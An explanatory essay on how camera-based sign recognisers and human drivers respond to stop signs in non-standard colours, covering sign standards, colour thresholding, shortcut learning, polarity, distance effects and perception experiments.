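# Recognition of black-and-white and other non-standard stop signs by machine vision and by human drivers

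## Stop signs, their standard design and the exceptions on the road

A stop sign requires drivers to stop completely at a junction or railway crossing and go on only when the way is clear. In most countries it is a red octagon with the word STOP, or a local equivalent, in white letters. Drivers have recognised these signs by eye for more than a century. Many cars now also have a camera and software that searches each image for stop signs, either to warn the driver or to stop the car automatically.

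In a private housing development, a driver may come to a stop sign with the usual shape, size and position but with white letters on a black background instead of a red one. Most people would expect the driver to stop. It is harder to predict how machine-vision software would respond, because it learns from photographs in which nearly every stop sign is red and may depend on that colour. No crash on the public record has been shown to result from a black-and-white stop sign, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a current production car on one. Much of what we can say about these signs is therefore inferred from experiments on similar ones.

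### The cues on a stop sign

A cue is a visible property that a person or a program can use to recognise a sign. The standard stop sign has at least five cues: a red face, an eight-sided outline, the word STOP, a white border, and a position beside the road just before a junction.

A black-and-white stop sign has no hue, the property that makes a colour red, green or blue, but it still has differences in luminance, the brightness of a surface or pixel regardless of hue. Its contrast polarity, meaning whether the letters or the background are lighter, depends on the design. White letters on black keep the light-on-dark polarity of the red sign, while black letters on white reverse it. A recogniser may therefore not treat the two kinds of black-and-white sign alike.

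A white-on-black stop sign differs from the ordinary red one more in hue than in brightness. The Federal Highway Administration (2024), which sets American sign standards, publishes daytime luminance limits for reflective sign sheeting, as a percentage of what a perfect white surface would reflect. For several common grades, red must fall between 2.5 and 12 per cent, and white must reach at least 27 per cent. The letters are therefore at least 2.25 times as bright as the red around them, and more than ten times as bright as the darkest permitted red. A greyscale photograph of a red stop sign shows the same pattern of pale letters on a dark face. Making the face black removes the hue but lowers the luminance by at most 12 percentage points.

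Designers made the cues overlap on purpose. Federal design guidance, which the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Wisconsin Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* reproduces, recommends combining size, shape, colour and contrast to draw attention, and size, shape, colour and a simple message to give a clear meaning. The overlap helps because snow can cover the word, red is hard to make out in poor light, and some drivers cannot read the language, which is why American highway officials argued in the 1920s that shape mattered more than wording. An octagon is also recognisable from behind, so a driver can tell that traffic coming the other way has to stop.

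In principle, shape is the best single cue for identifying a stop sign. The table of shapes in the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for stop signs and allows them no other shape. The agency also advises against mounting a second sign on the back where it would hide the outline. Red is also used on American yield, "do not enter" and "wrong way" signs, and the word "stop" also appears on rectangular signs telling drivers to "stop here on red" at traffic lights. A recogniser that used the outline well could therefore do without red, though the software in cars may not work that way.

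### From black on white to red

According to *History of the Stop Sign in America*, the earliest American stop sign on record went up in Detroit in 1915 and had black letters on white sheet metal, with no red. In other accounts, a Detroit police sergeant cut the corners off a plywood board and painted STOP on it in 1914. 99% Invisible's *Red, White & Sometimes Blue* suggests that black on white was meant to maximize contrast, though that is a guess about motive.

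A committee on common sign designs formed in 1922, and in 1923, according to 99% Invisible, the Mississippi Valley Association of State Highway Departments formalised the octagonal stop sign. Its members wanted drivers to associate particular shapes with particular dangers. The sign-reference site trafficsign.us summarises the resulting rule of thumb as more sides for a more critical message, with the circle, counted as having infinitely many sides, used to warn of railway crossings. The first octagonal stop signs were still black on white, and they measured 24 inches across because the stamping presses could handle that size.

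In 1924 the background of stop signs became yellow. Red was already the preferred colour, and a national safety conference recommended it that year, but no red material then available would last outdoors, according to an interview with the traffic-sign historian Gene Hawkins cited in Jalopnik's *Here's Why Stop Signs Are Red*. The signs stayed yellow for thirty years, mostly with black letters. A University of Vermont guide to dating old photographs by their road signs puts the change to today's white on red in 1954. The new background matched the red of traffic lights.

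Stop signs were therefore once normally black and white, always with black letters on a white background, though octagonal signs used these colors only briefly. The 1954 redesign changed the colors and also replaced dark letters on a light background with light letters on a dark one. The decorative white-on-black signs in private developments today follow this newer pattern rather than the early black-on-white design.

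### What the American standard requires

The national rulebook in the United States is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The edition in force is the Federal Highway Administration's *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1* (2025). The final rule adopting the revision (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 5 March 2026 and made technical and editorial corrections. None of the corrections listed in the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* alters the section on stop signs, so its 2023 wording still holds.

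That section requires a stop sign wherever traffic approaching an intersection must always come to a full stop. It forbids any second message on the face of the sign and any changeable electronic display. Its text does not give the sign's colour. It specifies white on red for the small ALL-WAY plaque that hangs below a stop sign at some junctions, but for the stop sign itself the Federal Highway Administration refers engineers to a companion volume of drawings, *Standard Highway Signs*, which has the force of the manual. The Maryland State Highway Administration's equivalent drawing specifies a white legend on a red background, both retroreflective, meaning that they reflect headlight beams back towards the vehicle. On an ordinary single-lane road the sign is 30 inches wide with letters 10 inches high.

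The manual's general rules on sign design allow engineers to make minor changes to details such as border width or word layout, but require that "all shapes and colors shall be as indicated", so engineers cannot change a sign's colour. A city that wanted to try white-on-black stop signs would first need federal permission for an experiment. Its application would have to include a hypothesis, an evaluation plan and a promise to restore the site within three months of the experiment ending.

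The manual also assigns meanings to colours, and recoloured stop signs fit them badly. Red means stop or prohibition. Black and white both indicate regulation in general, as on an American speed limit sign, so a black-and-white stop sign at least uses regulatory colours. Blue is for services, tourist information and evacuation routes. Green is for directions and permitted movements, which is nearly the opposite of a stop sign's purpose.

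The manual's list of target road users includes "driving automation systems" among the operators of motor vehicles, so uniform signs are officially meant for cameras as well as people.

### Which roads the standard covers

The manual applies to any road "open to public travel", regardless of who owns or pays for it, although people often assume that private land is exempt. Federal regulation defines the phrase to include toll roads and the roads within shopping centres, airports, sports arenas and similar private premises where the public may drive without access restrictions. Signs on these roads must have the same shape, colour and meaning as those on a public highway.

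The exclusions are narrow. The standard does not apply to roads inside private gated property if access is restricted at all times. Under the manual's definition, gates or guards must limit entry to residents, employees or other specifically authorised people. The standard also excludes parking areas, including their driving aisles, and places where private roads cross railways.

Applied to the black octagon in the housing development, these rules give different answers depending on the gate.

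- Behind a gate that always keeps the general public out, the federal standard does not reach the sign, and the owners may choose its colour unless state or local law stops them.
- With no gate, the street is open to public travel even though it is private, and the sign breaches the standard.
- If the gate stands open during the day, the wording gets awkward. The regulation covers places open "without access restrictions" and excludes those with restrictions "at all times", which leaves a part-time gate in between. The manual says "without full-time access restrictions", and on that reading the street is covered.

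The stop sign on a shopping centre's access road must be red, but federal rules do not require the same of a stop sign at the end of a parking aisle in the same centre. States can require it themselves, for example by adopting the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that would prohibit any non-conforming traffic sign on private property that the public uses.

Agencies must upgrade existing non-compliant signs through a gradual programme, and as a rule must replace worn-out ones with compliant signs. The manual governs which signs an owner may put up, but a driver's duty to obey them comes from state statute or local ordinance. Whether a driver who passes a black stop sign without stopping has broken the law therefore depends on the state and the road.

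### Stop signs that look different

A stop sign is non-standard if its colour, shape or wording departs from the standard in force where it stands. Japan's standard stop sign, an inverted red triangle, would be non-standard in Ohio. For machine recognition, a sign's legal status matters less than whether the training images included anything similar. A program trained on American photographs could have more trouble recognising the Japanese triangle than a black octagon.

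| Sign | Where it occurs | Cues that differ from a white STOP on a red octagon | Standard where it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue octagon | Private land in Hawaii | Hue | Depends on public access |
| Black or green octagon | Some private communities in the United States | Hue | Depends on public access |
| Inverted red triangle | Japan | Outline, wording | Yes |
| Circle enclosing an inverted triangle, dark lettering | Cuba | Outline, amount of red, polarity | Yes |
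| Octagon with a raised hand | Israel | No word | Yes |
| Octagon with yellow border and lettering | Nigeria | Colour of letters and border | Yes |

The blue, black and green octagons are the clearest examples of a change in colour alone, because they keep the standard outline, word and position. It is unclear how common they are. Sign sellers offer decorative stop signs in such colours, but this does not show how many stand at junctions.

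The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which most European countries follow, originally allowed two stop signs, a red octagon and a circular sign. The circular sign had a red circle around a red inverted triangle, on a white or yellow ground, with STOP in black or dark blue. A 2025 amendment removed it. This should narrow the range of signs a recogniser has to handle in future, but Cuba still has circular signs, and old photographs of them will remain in image collections for a long time.

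### Detectors, classifiers and confidence

Two kinds of program recognise signs. A classifier assigns an image, or a region of one, to one of a fixed list of classes. Given a close crop of the black octagon, it must assign a label from that list, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 30". A detector has a harder task because it must locate objects in a whole street scene as well as identify them. It typically draws a box around each object and attaches a label. A detector can therefore miss a sign altogether and produce no box, whereas a classifier receives the sign already cropped.

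Both learn from training data, a large set of images that people or other programs have labelled with the right answers. During training, each program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without anyone specifying which cues it should use.

A detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system drops any detection that scores below a threshold set by engineers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a red stop sign scores 0.95. If the same sign in black scores 0.6, the car still receives the message "stop sign here", but if it scores 0.45, the car receives nothing. A change of colour can therefore weaken recognition considerably without any visible effect, and then a small further loss from distance, rain or glare removes the sign from the output.

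## How an image recogniser comes to depend on red

Older systems depended on red because an engineer wrote a rule that searched the image for red pixels. Newer systems have no such rule, but training on photographs of red stop signs can make them almost as dependent on the colour, and nobody can discover this by reading their code.

### Colour as the first filter

The older programs worked in stages, usually starting with colour. *Road-Sign Detection and Recognition Based on Support Vector Machines* (Maldonado-Bascón, Lafuente-Arroyo and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical one for Spanish roads. It picks out pixels in road-sign colours, groups neighbouring ones into patches, checks each patch's outline, and only then tries to identify what is on the sign.

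Engineers call the first step colour thresholding. A camera stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. All three rise and fall with the light, so most researchers converted them into hue, saturation (how far a colour is from grey) and brightness before setting limits. *Optimized Method for Iranian Road Signs Detection and Recognition System* (Azad, Azad and Tavakoli Kazerooni, 2014) counts a pixel as red if, on scales from 0 to 1, its hue is between 0.8 and 0.94, its saturation is at least 0.45 and its brightness is at least 0.5.

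Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest of the red, green and blue values, divided by the largest. A plausible sign red of (180, 30, 40) has a saturation of 150/180, or 0.83. Black paint recorded by the camera as (30, 30, 32) has a saturation of 0.06, and white paint recorded as (240, 240, 235) has a saturation of 0.02. Both are far below the 0.45 minimum, so a program with this rule discards a black-and-white sign before checking its outline.

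Relaxing the limit would not make the sign recognisable. Gómez-Moreno, Maldonado-Bascón and colleagues (2010) point out in *Goal Evaluation of Segmentation Algorithms for Traffic Sign Recognition* that hue is undefined when saturation is zero. When saturation is close to zero, hue is mostly camera noise. If the black pixel changes from (30, 30, 32) to (32, 30, 30), which no human eye would notice, its hue jumps from blue to red. Limits tuned on one set of photographs can also reject an ordinary red sign in another. The sample red above, for example, has a hue of 0.99, which is outside the Iranian window.

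The last stage of the Spanish system shrank each surviving patch to a greyscale image of 31 by 31 pixels and passed it to a classifier. The classifier might have recognised white letters on a black face quite well, but a black face would never have reached it. Colour also limited the possible answers, because the program compared a patch found through its red pixels only with red signs of the same shape.

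Checking shape first makes little difference if the colour test is still compulsory. Azad and colleagues' program first computes 4π times a patch's area divided by the square of its perimeter, and keeps patches that score between 0.9 and 1. A perfect circle scores 1 and a regular octagon scores 0.95, so a black stop sign would pass this roundness test and then fail the test for red.

The Spanish group added a second test to pick out white signs. Their program averages the differences between a pixel's three colour values, divides by 20, and treats the pixel as colourless if the result is below 1. The sample red comes out at 5, and the sample black and white are both below 0.2. In the 2010 version, the program labels a colourless pixel white only if it is also bright. It sorts pixels into red, blue, yellow and white, with no category for black.

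The two kinds of black-and-white stop sign should therefore fail differently in such a system. If the letters are black on white, the program detects the face as a pale, roundish patch, compares it with round white signs and probably misclassifies it. A sign with white letters on black is more likely to go undetected, because its face fits none of the program's colour categories and only the letters and thin border are picked out. Some other systems of the period searched only for red and blue and would have missed both signs.

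Engineers still had good reasons to rely on colour. Gómez-Moreno and colleagues ran their whole recognition system on 313 difficult images, changing only the first stage. Methods based on colour limits gave the best overall results. Methods that looked for edges were slower and produced far too many false detections, although they did best on a sign that was entirely white. Detection without hue was therefore already possible, but most designers were unwilling to accept the slower speed and extra false detections.

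### Learned recognisers and the easiest cue

Sign recognition still usually involves detection followed by classification, as *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) describes it, but neural networks now do both. YOLO, a family of fast detectors, has become popular for this. These networks have no stage that requires a pixel to be red. Training alone sets their millions of internal numbers, called weights.

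If every stop sign in the training set is red, has eight sides and carries the word STOP, any one of these cues would be enough to identify the signs. A network that relied on red alone could score perfectly on those images and still fail to recognise a black stop sign. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it works on the training images but fails when conditions change.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small synthetic images of simple shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed. All three types of network relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two of them sorted the test images by colour almost without error, but by any other cue they did no better than the 33 per cent expected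 from guessing among three classes. The third, a 20-layer ResNet (a common design for image recognition), also picked up some size and shape. Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking of cues.

Networks probably come to depend on red because colour is a simple cue. A network can recognise a colour from a single pixel, as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) observes, whereas a shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks favoured the simpler of two equally good cues, but also began to use the harder one once the simpler one had become unreliable.

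A network trained on photographs of everyday objects, however, favoured shape over colour. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given an object and two possible matches, one in shape and one in colour, the network chose the shape match 68 per cent of the time on one test set and 97 per cent on another. This is largely consistent with the synthetic experiments, because cars and chairs come in many colours, so a network trained on them gains little from colour, while nearly all stop signs are red.

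### A worked example with two cues

A very small model shows how the dependence arises. Suppose a program must decide whether a sign is a stop sign (label y = +1) or another sign (y = −1) from two numbers, x = (colour, shape). In the training data the two numbers always agree, but colour is the stronger signal. Every stop sign has x = (2, 1) and every other sign has x = (−2, −1), so x = y(2, 1).

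The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. It then converts the score into a probability that the sign is a stop sign, using the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the score increases.

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With the usual error measure for this model, log(1 + e^(−ys)), each image moves the weights in the direction of y times x, by an amount proportional to the probability that the program currently gives to the wrong answer. Here y times x is y²(2, 1), which is always (2, 1) because y² is 1. Every image therefore moves the weights in the same direction, whether or not it shows a stop sign, and they stay in the ratio 2:1 throughout training.

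Say training stops when the weights are 2 and 1.

- The standard red sign scores 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, a probability of 0.993.
- With the colour removed, the inputs are (0, 1) and the score is 1, a probability of 0.73.
- With the colour reversed, so that it points to some other sign, the inputs are (−2, 1) and the score is −3, a probability of 0.05.

Colour supplies four of the five points, although its signal was only twice as strong. This is because the larger input gets a larger weight and is then multiplied by that weight.

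More training on the same images does not correct this. If the weights double to 4 and 2, the probability for the colourless sign rises to 0.88, but the probability for the reversed one falls to about 0.002. Training also becomes very slow. At a score of 5 the program gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.007, so each image changes the weights about 75 times less than at the start. By then, colour has removed nearly all the error that could have increased the weight on shape.

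A white-on-black sign is perhaps closest to the case with colour removed. A black-on-white sign may be closer to reversal in the United States, where a white face suggests a speed limit sign. This is a guess about real networks that cannot be tested with this model.

### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is other red signs. Suppose the training set contains equally many stop signs and red signs that are not stop signs, the latter with the values (2, −1) and the label −1. Each of these other signs pushes the weights along (−2, 1), so the two groups' pushes on colour cancel and the colour weight stays at zero. Real training sets do contain red yield and "do not enter" signs, so training gives a classifier some push to learn more than "red". The push is weaker for a detector, because most of what it must reject is road, sky, trees and walls, and red separates a stop sign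 from these rather well.

The model is also given its two cues directly, whereas a network must extract them from pixels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with two cues, made the less reliable one more available, and compared each trained model with the best possible classifier for the same data. Linear models, like the one above, stayed close to the best classifier. Adding a single layer with a nonlinear step produced a clear bias towards the more available cue, and deeper networks were more biased.

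The linear models came out nearly unbiased, whereas the worked example, which is also linear, relies heavily on colour. The difference lies in the data. The cues in those models' training data sometimes disagreed, and each disagreement could help correct the model, but the cues in the worked example never disagree. If that is right, a deep network has two problems with stop signs: the cues always agree in its training images, and its structure inclines it towards whichever cue is easiest to extract.

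Larger cues tend to be easier to extract. In a second experiment, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and made the colour of each shape predictive of the label. An 18-layer ResNet favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On a stop sign, the red face covers most of the surface, while the corners that make it an octagon take up very little.

Rare exceptions in the training set may not help much either. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks trained on clusters of similar images. They proved that the networks learn features of the largest clusters fastest and, where images within a cluster vary, that these features also keep more influence after training. In a rough calculation from their formula, a cluster with 95 per cent of the images gets a weight of 0.49 and an unrelated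 cluster with 5 per cent gets 0.05, if the spread within each cluster and the distance of each centre from zero are both set to 1. The weights become nearly equal if the images hardly vary, but photographs of road signs vary a great deal. Experiments with larger networks, including an 18-layer ResNet, agreed with the general pattern.

None of this determines how much a given production network depends on red. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) reviews studies in which the value of colour varies with the task and the model. Training a network to attend to shape does not guarantee that it will cope better without colour. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained that way coped no better with greyscale photographs than an ordinary one. For stop signs, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in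 Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that recognition software relied mainly on shape and colour, while people relied mainly on the word.

### Luminance and polarity

A recogniser that uses brightness well still has plenty of information when the hue is removed, because the sample red is much darker than white. Digital images normally use an encoding called sRGB, which uses more of its range for dark tones. Reversing that encoding converts the sample red, (180, 30, 40), to 0.456 of the maximum for red, 0.013 for green and 0.021 for blue. The eye is much more sensitive to green than to blue, so the standard luminance formula weights the three values by 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. The weighted total is 0.108, compared with 1 for white, and is within the range that federal rules allow for red sign sheeting.

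Many programs skip the decoding and average the stored values with slightly different weights. This makes the red about 76 on the scale from 0 to 255, a dark grey. Either way, the standard sign still has light letters on a dark background in greyscale. Of the two black-and-white signs, only the one with black letters on white reverses this.

Reversing light and dark leaves the eight sides, the corners and the outlines of the letters in the same positions. A program that measures only how sharply brightness changes at each edge, and which way the edge runs, therefore gets nearly the same result. But the direction of each change is reversed. As you move from left to right into the upright of the T, brightness goes up on a red sign and down on a black-on-white one. The average brightness of the face also changes from dark to light.

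Whether this matters depends on what the recogniser measures. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports a comparison from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a 2011 competition with more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes. They gave the same simple classifier two descriptions of each image, both based on counting edges by orientation. Only one recorded whether brightness rose or fell across each edge. The classifier got 95.68 per cent of the images right with this information and 93.18 per cent without it. A designer aiming for accuracy on standard signs would therefore include it, which would make the recogniser more sensitive to reversed polarity (light and dark swapped).

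Neural networks also tend to distinguish pale letters on a dark ground from dark letters on a pale one. Their first layers apply small filters, each of which responds to a pattern such as a pale stroke on a dark ground. In many networks, the next step replaces every negative response with zero. The pale-stroke filter responds negatively to the letters on a black-on-white stop sign, so its response to them becomes zero. The network will almost certainly have other filters for dark strokes on a pale ground, since so many signs use them, but training will have tied these to speed limits and other black-on-white signs rather than to the word STOP.

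The outer edge of the sign should be affected less than the letters. Training images show the sign against both bright sky and dark trees, so it is sometimes darker than its background and sometimes lighter, whereas the letters on standard stop signs are always lighter than the red around them.

### How distance weakens shape and wording

A recogniser can use outline and lettering in place of red only if the camera resolves them. An object's width in the image, in pixels, is its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance from the camera. The table below uses a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a reasonable round figure for a forward-facing camera, and the standard 30-inch sign, which is 0.762 metres wide and has 10-inch (0.254-metre) letters. The last column shows how far each corner of the octagon projects beyond the largest circle that fits inside it.

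| Distance | Width of sign | Height of letters | Projection of corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 5 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 10 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 25 m | 61 pixels | 20 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

At 100 metres the octagon differs from a circle by less than a pixel at each corner, which is why Maldonado-Bascón and colleagues treated octagons as circles at longer distances. The letters in STOP are five pixels high, with strokes about one pixel wide or less, and slight blur will merge them into a pale band. Yet the face still covers nearly 200 pixels, almost all of them red apart from the letters and border. Colour is the cue that remains clearest at a distance, so using it helps a network find stop signs early.

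A white-on-black sign at that range is a small, dark, roundish patch with a pale stripe across it, and a street scene contains many similar things. As the car approaches, the corners and letters become clear, making the sign easier to identify. A recogniser that can use shape may therefore still detect the black sign, but later than it would a red one.

Small images of signs are hard to recognise even when the colour is right. In the German competition, the human volunteers and every method did worst on the smallest signs. The best volunteer made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, which is the size of a 30-inch stop sign about 34 metres from this camera.

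### The pull of a closed list

A classifier can only assign a sign to a class on its list, so an unfamiliar sign goes to whichever class it resembles most. The usual last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values add up to 1. If a black-on-white stop sign scores 1 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and −1 for "yield", softmax turns these scores into about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, and the program reports a speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.71.

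The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. If all three scores dropped by 5 because the sign looked much less like anything in the training set, the results would be the same. To reject the sign, the program would need a class for "none of these" or a separate check for unfamiliar input.

An American speed limit sign has black characters on a white face, like a black-on-white stop sign. The speed limit sign is an upright rectangle and the stop sign an octagon, but a network that has learned to identify stop signs by their redness may give the outline too little weight. A large share of speed limit signs in the training data can make confusion more likely. They made up a third of the German images, and Stallkamp and colleagues found that, as a result, their simple linear classifier easily mistook other round signs for speed limits. A distant octagon also looks nearly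 round, but German speed limit signs have a red rim that a black-on-white stop sign lacks, so the closest match for a recogniser trained on German signs might be one of the colourless signs that end a restriction.

A stop sign with white letters on black doesn't obviously resemble another common road sign, so it is harder to predict which label a classifier would choose. A detector can also treat a region as background, so it might well detect no sign at all.

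### Greyscale recognition on the German benchmark

One well-known result conflicts with the argument so far, which suggests that removing colour should seriously reduce accuracy. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun entered the German competition in 2011 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. With colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it classified 98.97 per cent of the first-round test images correctly. They then built versions that received only greyscale images, and the best of these reached 99.17 per cent.

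The improvement is small, about 25 images in a test set of some 12,600. The network without colour was also larger, so the comparison does not show that removing colour helped. But the result shows that a network with no information about hue can recognise German road signs, including stop signs, about as well as people can.

In the final round, on new images, the team's greyscale network scored 98.31 per cent. The winning entry, a committee of networks that used colour, scored 99.46 per cent, and the human average was 98.84 per cent. The greyscale network did fairly well on signs with distinctive shapes (98.63 per cent) and worst on signs that end a restriction (94.44 per cent, against 99.72 per cent for the winner). These signs are white discs with dark markings, and without colour they look more like the red-rimmed signs they cancel. Other methods also did poorly on them, so the missing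 colour may be only part of the explanation. By 2018 the record had reached 99.71 per cent, according to *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025), so this benchmark leaves little room to measure what colour contributes.

Sermanet and LeCun removed colour before training, so their network could not learn to depend on red. In the two-cue example, this is equivalent to setting the first number to zero in every training image, so that all the weight goes to shape. A network trained in colour may have relied on red and learned shape poorly, which would make a black-and-white stop sign harder for it to recognise.

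The winning committee's errors partly illustrate that second situation. More than 15 per cent of them came from a single sign, a yellow diamond that marks a priority road. The committee misclassified about half the images of that sign, all so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally recognise the sign easily because no other sign has its shape. The committee, though highly accurate overall, evidently did not recognise these images by their outline, which should have been enough. Overexposure removes contrast as well as hue, however, so these errors do not isolate the effect of losing colour.

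Networks trained on greyscale images should handle white-on-black stop signs very differently from black-on-white ones. Sermanet and LeCun also normalised the contrast of their images, which removes most of the remaining difference between a dark red face and a black one. A white-on-black sign would then look almost like the standard sign, while a black-on-white sign would look almost like its negative.

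### Colourful and plain signs on American roads

The German competition tested only classifiers. American signs exposed a weakness in a detection method that had found every prohibitory sign in a German detection test. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) trained the method on American signs in *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads*. The method described each part of the image through ten channels, seven for edges and three for colour, and learned which combinations marked a sign. The smallest sign it looked for was 15 pixels across, the size of a 30-inch stop sign at 100 metres in the table above.

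| Type of sign | Signs detected | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 93.6% | 0.09 |
| Yellow warning diamonds | 89.2% | 0.09 |
| Speed limit signs | 47.7% | 1.64 |

The stop signs and diamond-shaped signs that the detector missed were mostly tiny or badly lit, but many of the speed limit signs it missed were in good condition. Møgelmose and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit sign's design, a white rectangle with neither a distinctive shape nor a colour that stands out. They tried leaving a margin around the training images to make the edges easier to detect, but this did not help.

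The drop from 93.6 to 47.7 per cent cannot be attributed to the loss of red alone, because speed limit signs lack a distinctive outline as well as a distinctive colour. A black stop sign still has its octagon, so such a system could detect it at a rate between those two figures. The rate could also be lower than both, because the detector was trained only on red stop signs.

The same study shows why an occasional miss matters little. Møgelmose and colleagues added a tracker, which follows a sign from one video frame to the next and accepts it after three detections in a row. It registered 76 of 77 stop signs, with about nine detections for each. If frames were independent, a detector that succeeds 93.6 per cent of the time would detect a sign in any given three consecutive frames with a probability of 0.82. For a detector that succeeds 47.7 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.11.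 Real frames are not independent, and this makes matters worse for a black sign because its face is black in every frame, whereas glare or a passing lorry may affect only one.

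## How drivers recognise a stop sign, and when they miss one

To obey a stop sign, a driver has to notice it, identify it as a stop sign, understand that it requires a stop, and then brake. Replacing red with black removes a cue that helps drivers notice and identify the sign. It should affect understanding less, because the word STOP is still on the face. Braking depends at least as much on the driver as on the sign.

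### Noticing the sign

Fitzpatrick, Chrysler and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Modern Traffic Control Devices to Improve Safety at Rural Intersections* that drivers respond to a stop sign's colour and shape long before they can read the word on it. The researchers had people drive an instrumented car around a closed course in Texas, and measured separately the distances at which they recognised each sign and could read its words. Drivers recognised all the stop signs, with or without added lights, from further away than the distance they needed to stop.

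That result applies to alert drivers in clear weather. The early response is also attributed to colour and shape together, so we can't tell how much of it would remain if the octagon were black.

If drivers could recognise a stop sign only by reading the word, they would have to be close enough to make out the letters. An American rule of thumb allows 30 feet of reading distance for each inch of letter height, so the standard 10-inch letters are legible from about 91 metres. Highway designers commonly assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared. On those assumptions, a car needs about 46 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 150 metres from 55. A driver could therefore read the word in time to stop on a residential street, but not on a fast rural road unless the car was already slowing down.

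Brewer, Avant and Woodman (1984), in *Perception and Interpretation of Advance Warning Signs on County Roads*, studied how people notice signs on a much shorter timescale. Thirty people in Iowa looked at a jumble of road-sign fragments. A sign or a blank briefly replaced the jumble, and they said which they had seen. The experimenters shortened the flashes until each person was only guessing, at an average of 24 milliseconds. They then counted how often people still detected each of 16 signs.

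People detected stop and "do not enter" signs 55 per cent of the time, and signs telling drivers to slow down, go left or go right 44 to 46 per cent of the time. Red does not seem to be the whole explanation, although three of the four signs with a stop message were red. When Brewer and colleagues compared signs without colour, people detected "do not enter" 57 per cent of the time, "keep left" 47 per cent and "keep right" 43 per cent. The researchers concluded that the brain begins to extract a sign's meaning before the driver is aware of seeing anything.

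That seems a lot to conclude from three signs. "Do not enter" also has more letters than "keep left", and people in this experiment generally detected words better than symbols (51 per cent against 44). The comparison can't separate the effect of a sign's meaning from the effect of its appearance. It shows that a sign with a stop message can keep an advantage without colour, although the stop sign itself was not among the three.

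### Identifying shape and colour in a brief flash

The most detailed measurements are much older. *An Investigation of the Design and Performance of Traffic Control Devices* (Markowitz, Dietrich and colleagues, 1968) reports experiments that the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman ran for the US government. In the first experiment, about thirty observers saw ten blank shapes, including an octagon, in flashes of 15 to 30 milliseconds. Visual noise came before and after each flash to limit how long the image lasted in the eye. The observers had to choose one of the ten shapes every time, even when unsure. Each shape appeared both in black on white and in white on black.

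The experimenters used a measure called d′ (d-prime), which accounts for false alarms as well as correct answers. The percentage of correct answers alone would be misleading, because an observer who always answered "octagon" would never miss one. To calculate d′, each rate is converted into a position on a normal curve, and the false-alarm position is subtracted from the correct-answer position. Observers called the black octagon an octagon 33.3 per cent of the time, which is 0.43 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. They called other shapes octagons 3.1 per cent of the time, which is 1.87 standard deviations below, so d′ is 1.44. A value of 0 would mean that they could not tell octagons from other shapes.

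In a second experiment, nine observers did the same task with red, yellow, green and blue shapes.

| Octagon shown | Correctly called an octagon | Other shapes called an octagon | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 33% | 3.1% | 1.44 |
| White on black | 22% | 4.1% | 0.98 |
| Red | 66% | 3.8% | 2.16 |
| Yellow | 63% | 3.5% | 2.08 |
| Green | 49% | 2.6% | 1.86 |
| Blue | 57% | 5.2% | 1.82 |

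The figures in this table can safely be compared only within each experiment. They do not show that red octagons are twice as easy to recognise as black ones, because the first two rows come from different people, and the observers in the colour experiment each did fifteen daily sessions, against a minimum of ten in the other. There is also a problem with the black-and-white figures. Another table in the report pools the two versions and gives a higher octagon score than either version has separately, which is impossible if all three scores come from the same flashes. I trust the direction of the differences more than their size.

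In the colour experiment, red had the highest d′, but not by much. Markowitz and colleagues concluded that colour makes no drastic difference to how well people recognise a shape. This is fairly reassuring for a blue or green stop sign, at least once the driver is looking at it.

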